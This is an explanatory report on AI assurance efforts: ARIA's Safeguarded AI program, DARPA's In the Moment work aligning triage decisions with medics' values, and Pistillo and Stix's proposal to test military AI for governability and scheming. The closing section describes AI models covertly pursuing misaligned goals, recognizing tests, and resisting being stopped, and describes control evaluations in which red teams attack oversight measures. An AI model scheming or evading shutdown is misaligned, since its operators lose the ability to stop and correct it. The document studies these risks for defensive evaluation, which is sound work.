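The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program based on these ideas. The plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could run parts of the economy under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only with a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. David Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, directed the program.

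The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialized ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later canceled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some aim to contain AI agents or protect code on Android phones.

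Nora Ammann took over the program from Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser, and it should end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. DARPA's work partly influenced the program's new focus. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, earlier led DARPA's HACMS program, in which formally verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

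The present version is more achievable than the original. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification without anyone having to trust the AI that wrote it, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the guarantee covers only the program, not the AI. The original question of how to deploy a powerful general agent safely has become less central.

Ammann acknowledges that as AI writes more of the proofs, more depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. She also writes that how much the program can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are." The tools reduce the need to trust an AI system, but people may still rely on one to help them write the specification.

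### In the Moment and the values of individual medics

DARPA has also funded research on alignment in a narrower sense. Its In the Moment program (ITM), announced in 2022, aims for automated decision-makers to choose as a particular trusted person would when experts disagree, such as over which casualty to treat first. DARPA (2025) distinguishes this from training AI to perform a task competently.

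1. A medic answers a series of triage dilemmas that have no agreed right answer.
2. Researchers turn the answers into a profile of attributes, such as how strongly the medic favors saving the most lives.
3. A language model rates how well each option in a new dilemma reflects those attributes, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the profile. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes this version, one of several.
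4. The medic reviews decisions by anonymous decision-makers and reports how far they would trust each one.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The unadjusted model treats the thief first. When set to weigh moral desert heavily, it treats the other patient first.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured alignment with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of the medic's choices, $Q$ the distribution of the AI's choices and $M$ the average of the two, it is

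$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose the medic chooses to save the most lives in 80 percent of dilemmas. The divergence is about 0.01 from an AI that does so in 70 percent and 0.28 from one that does so in 20 percent. Cohn and colleagues compared whole distributions because matching on a single average score had given similar results for good and bad matches.

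The first proper test, with 32 medical professionals, found no significant link between alignment and trust. The researchers had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, though their earlier analysis suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. After they revised the scenarios, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. This result is weaker evidence because they developed the method after seeing the earlier scores fail.

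A later evaluation, McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, gave clearer results. It tested 64 military medical personnel on four attributes, including how far they favored their own unit and how much they weighed their own safety. When forced to choose, participants preferred to delegate to the aligned AI over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time. Alignment also predicted trust ratings, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so it explained roughly 5 percent of the variation.

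Kitware reports that the program's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the method to cybersecurity. The UK also tried the method in October 2025, when military medics reviewed decisions they thought were a fellow medic's and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

ITM shows that researchers can measure some human values and steer a model toward them. But the property in any resulting guarantee would be similarity to a person's choices on a few attributes, and the inputs would be dilemmas like the tested ones. It would therefore be a reliability guarantee whose specification is about values. A close match also doesn't make a decision right. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an AI that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could break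 the law. People may also trust a decision-maker who agrees with them even when both are wrong.

### Testing whether people can stop a system

If testers can't establish what a system is trying to do, they can still check whether its operators can stop it. The Pentagon's ethical principles already require AI to be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, propose testing governability alongside reliability. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for scheming, the hidden pursuit of misaligned goals.

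Pistillo and Stix recommend that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies test models for scheming, first in controlled settings and then in realistic ones, starting with low stakes and few permissions. Agencies should decide before each test what results they would accept. They could also write those results into contracts for prototypes and buy the finished product only if the model achieves them. Pistillo and Stix compare the process to a background check, because such tests can find evidence against a model but can't guarantee that it will behave as intended.

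Whether a commercial model counts as aligned also depends on whose intentions matter. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can follow its developer's published rules and still conflict with a government user, for example over weapons research. A model that refuses such work may be aligned with the company but unreliable for the Pentagon. The operator's ability to shut the model down is useful in either case.

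Governability is also easier to specify than good aims. A test can require that a stop order take effect within a set time, whatever the system is doing. The time allowed depends on the task, since a bad fuel plan may take days to cause harm and an autonomous weapon may take seconds.

For this part, Pistillo and Stix recommend control evaluations, in which a red team attacks the control measures as a misaligned model might. These evaluations treat the system itself as the adversary, much as GARD treated an outside attacker. They also reduce the problem of models recognizing tests, because the result no longer depends on whether the model misbehaves during the test. However, the red team must be at least as good as the model at finding weaknesses.
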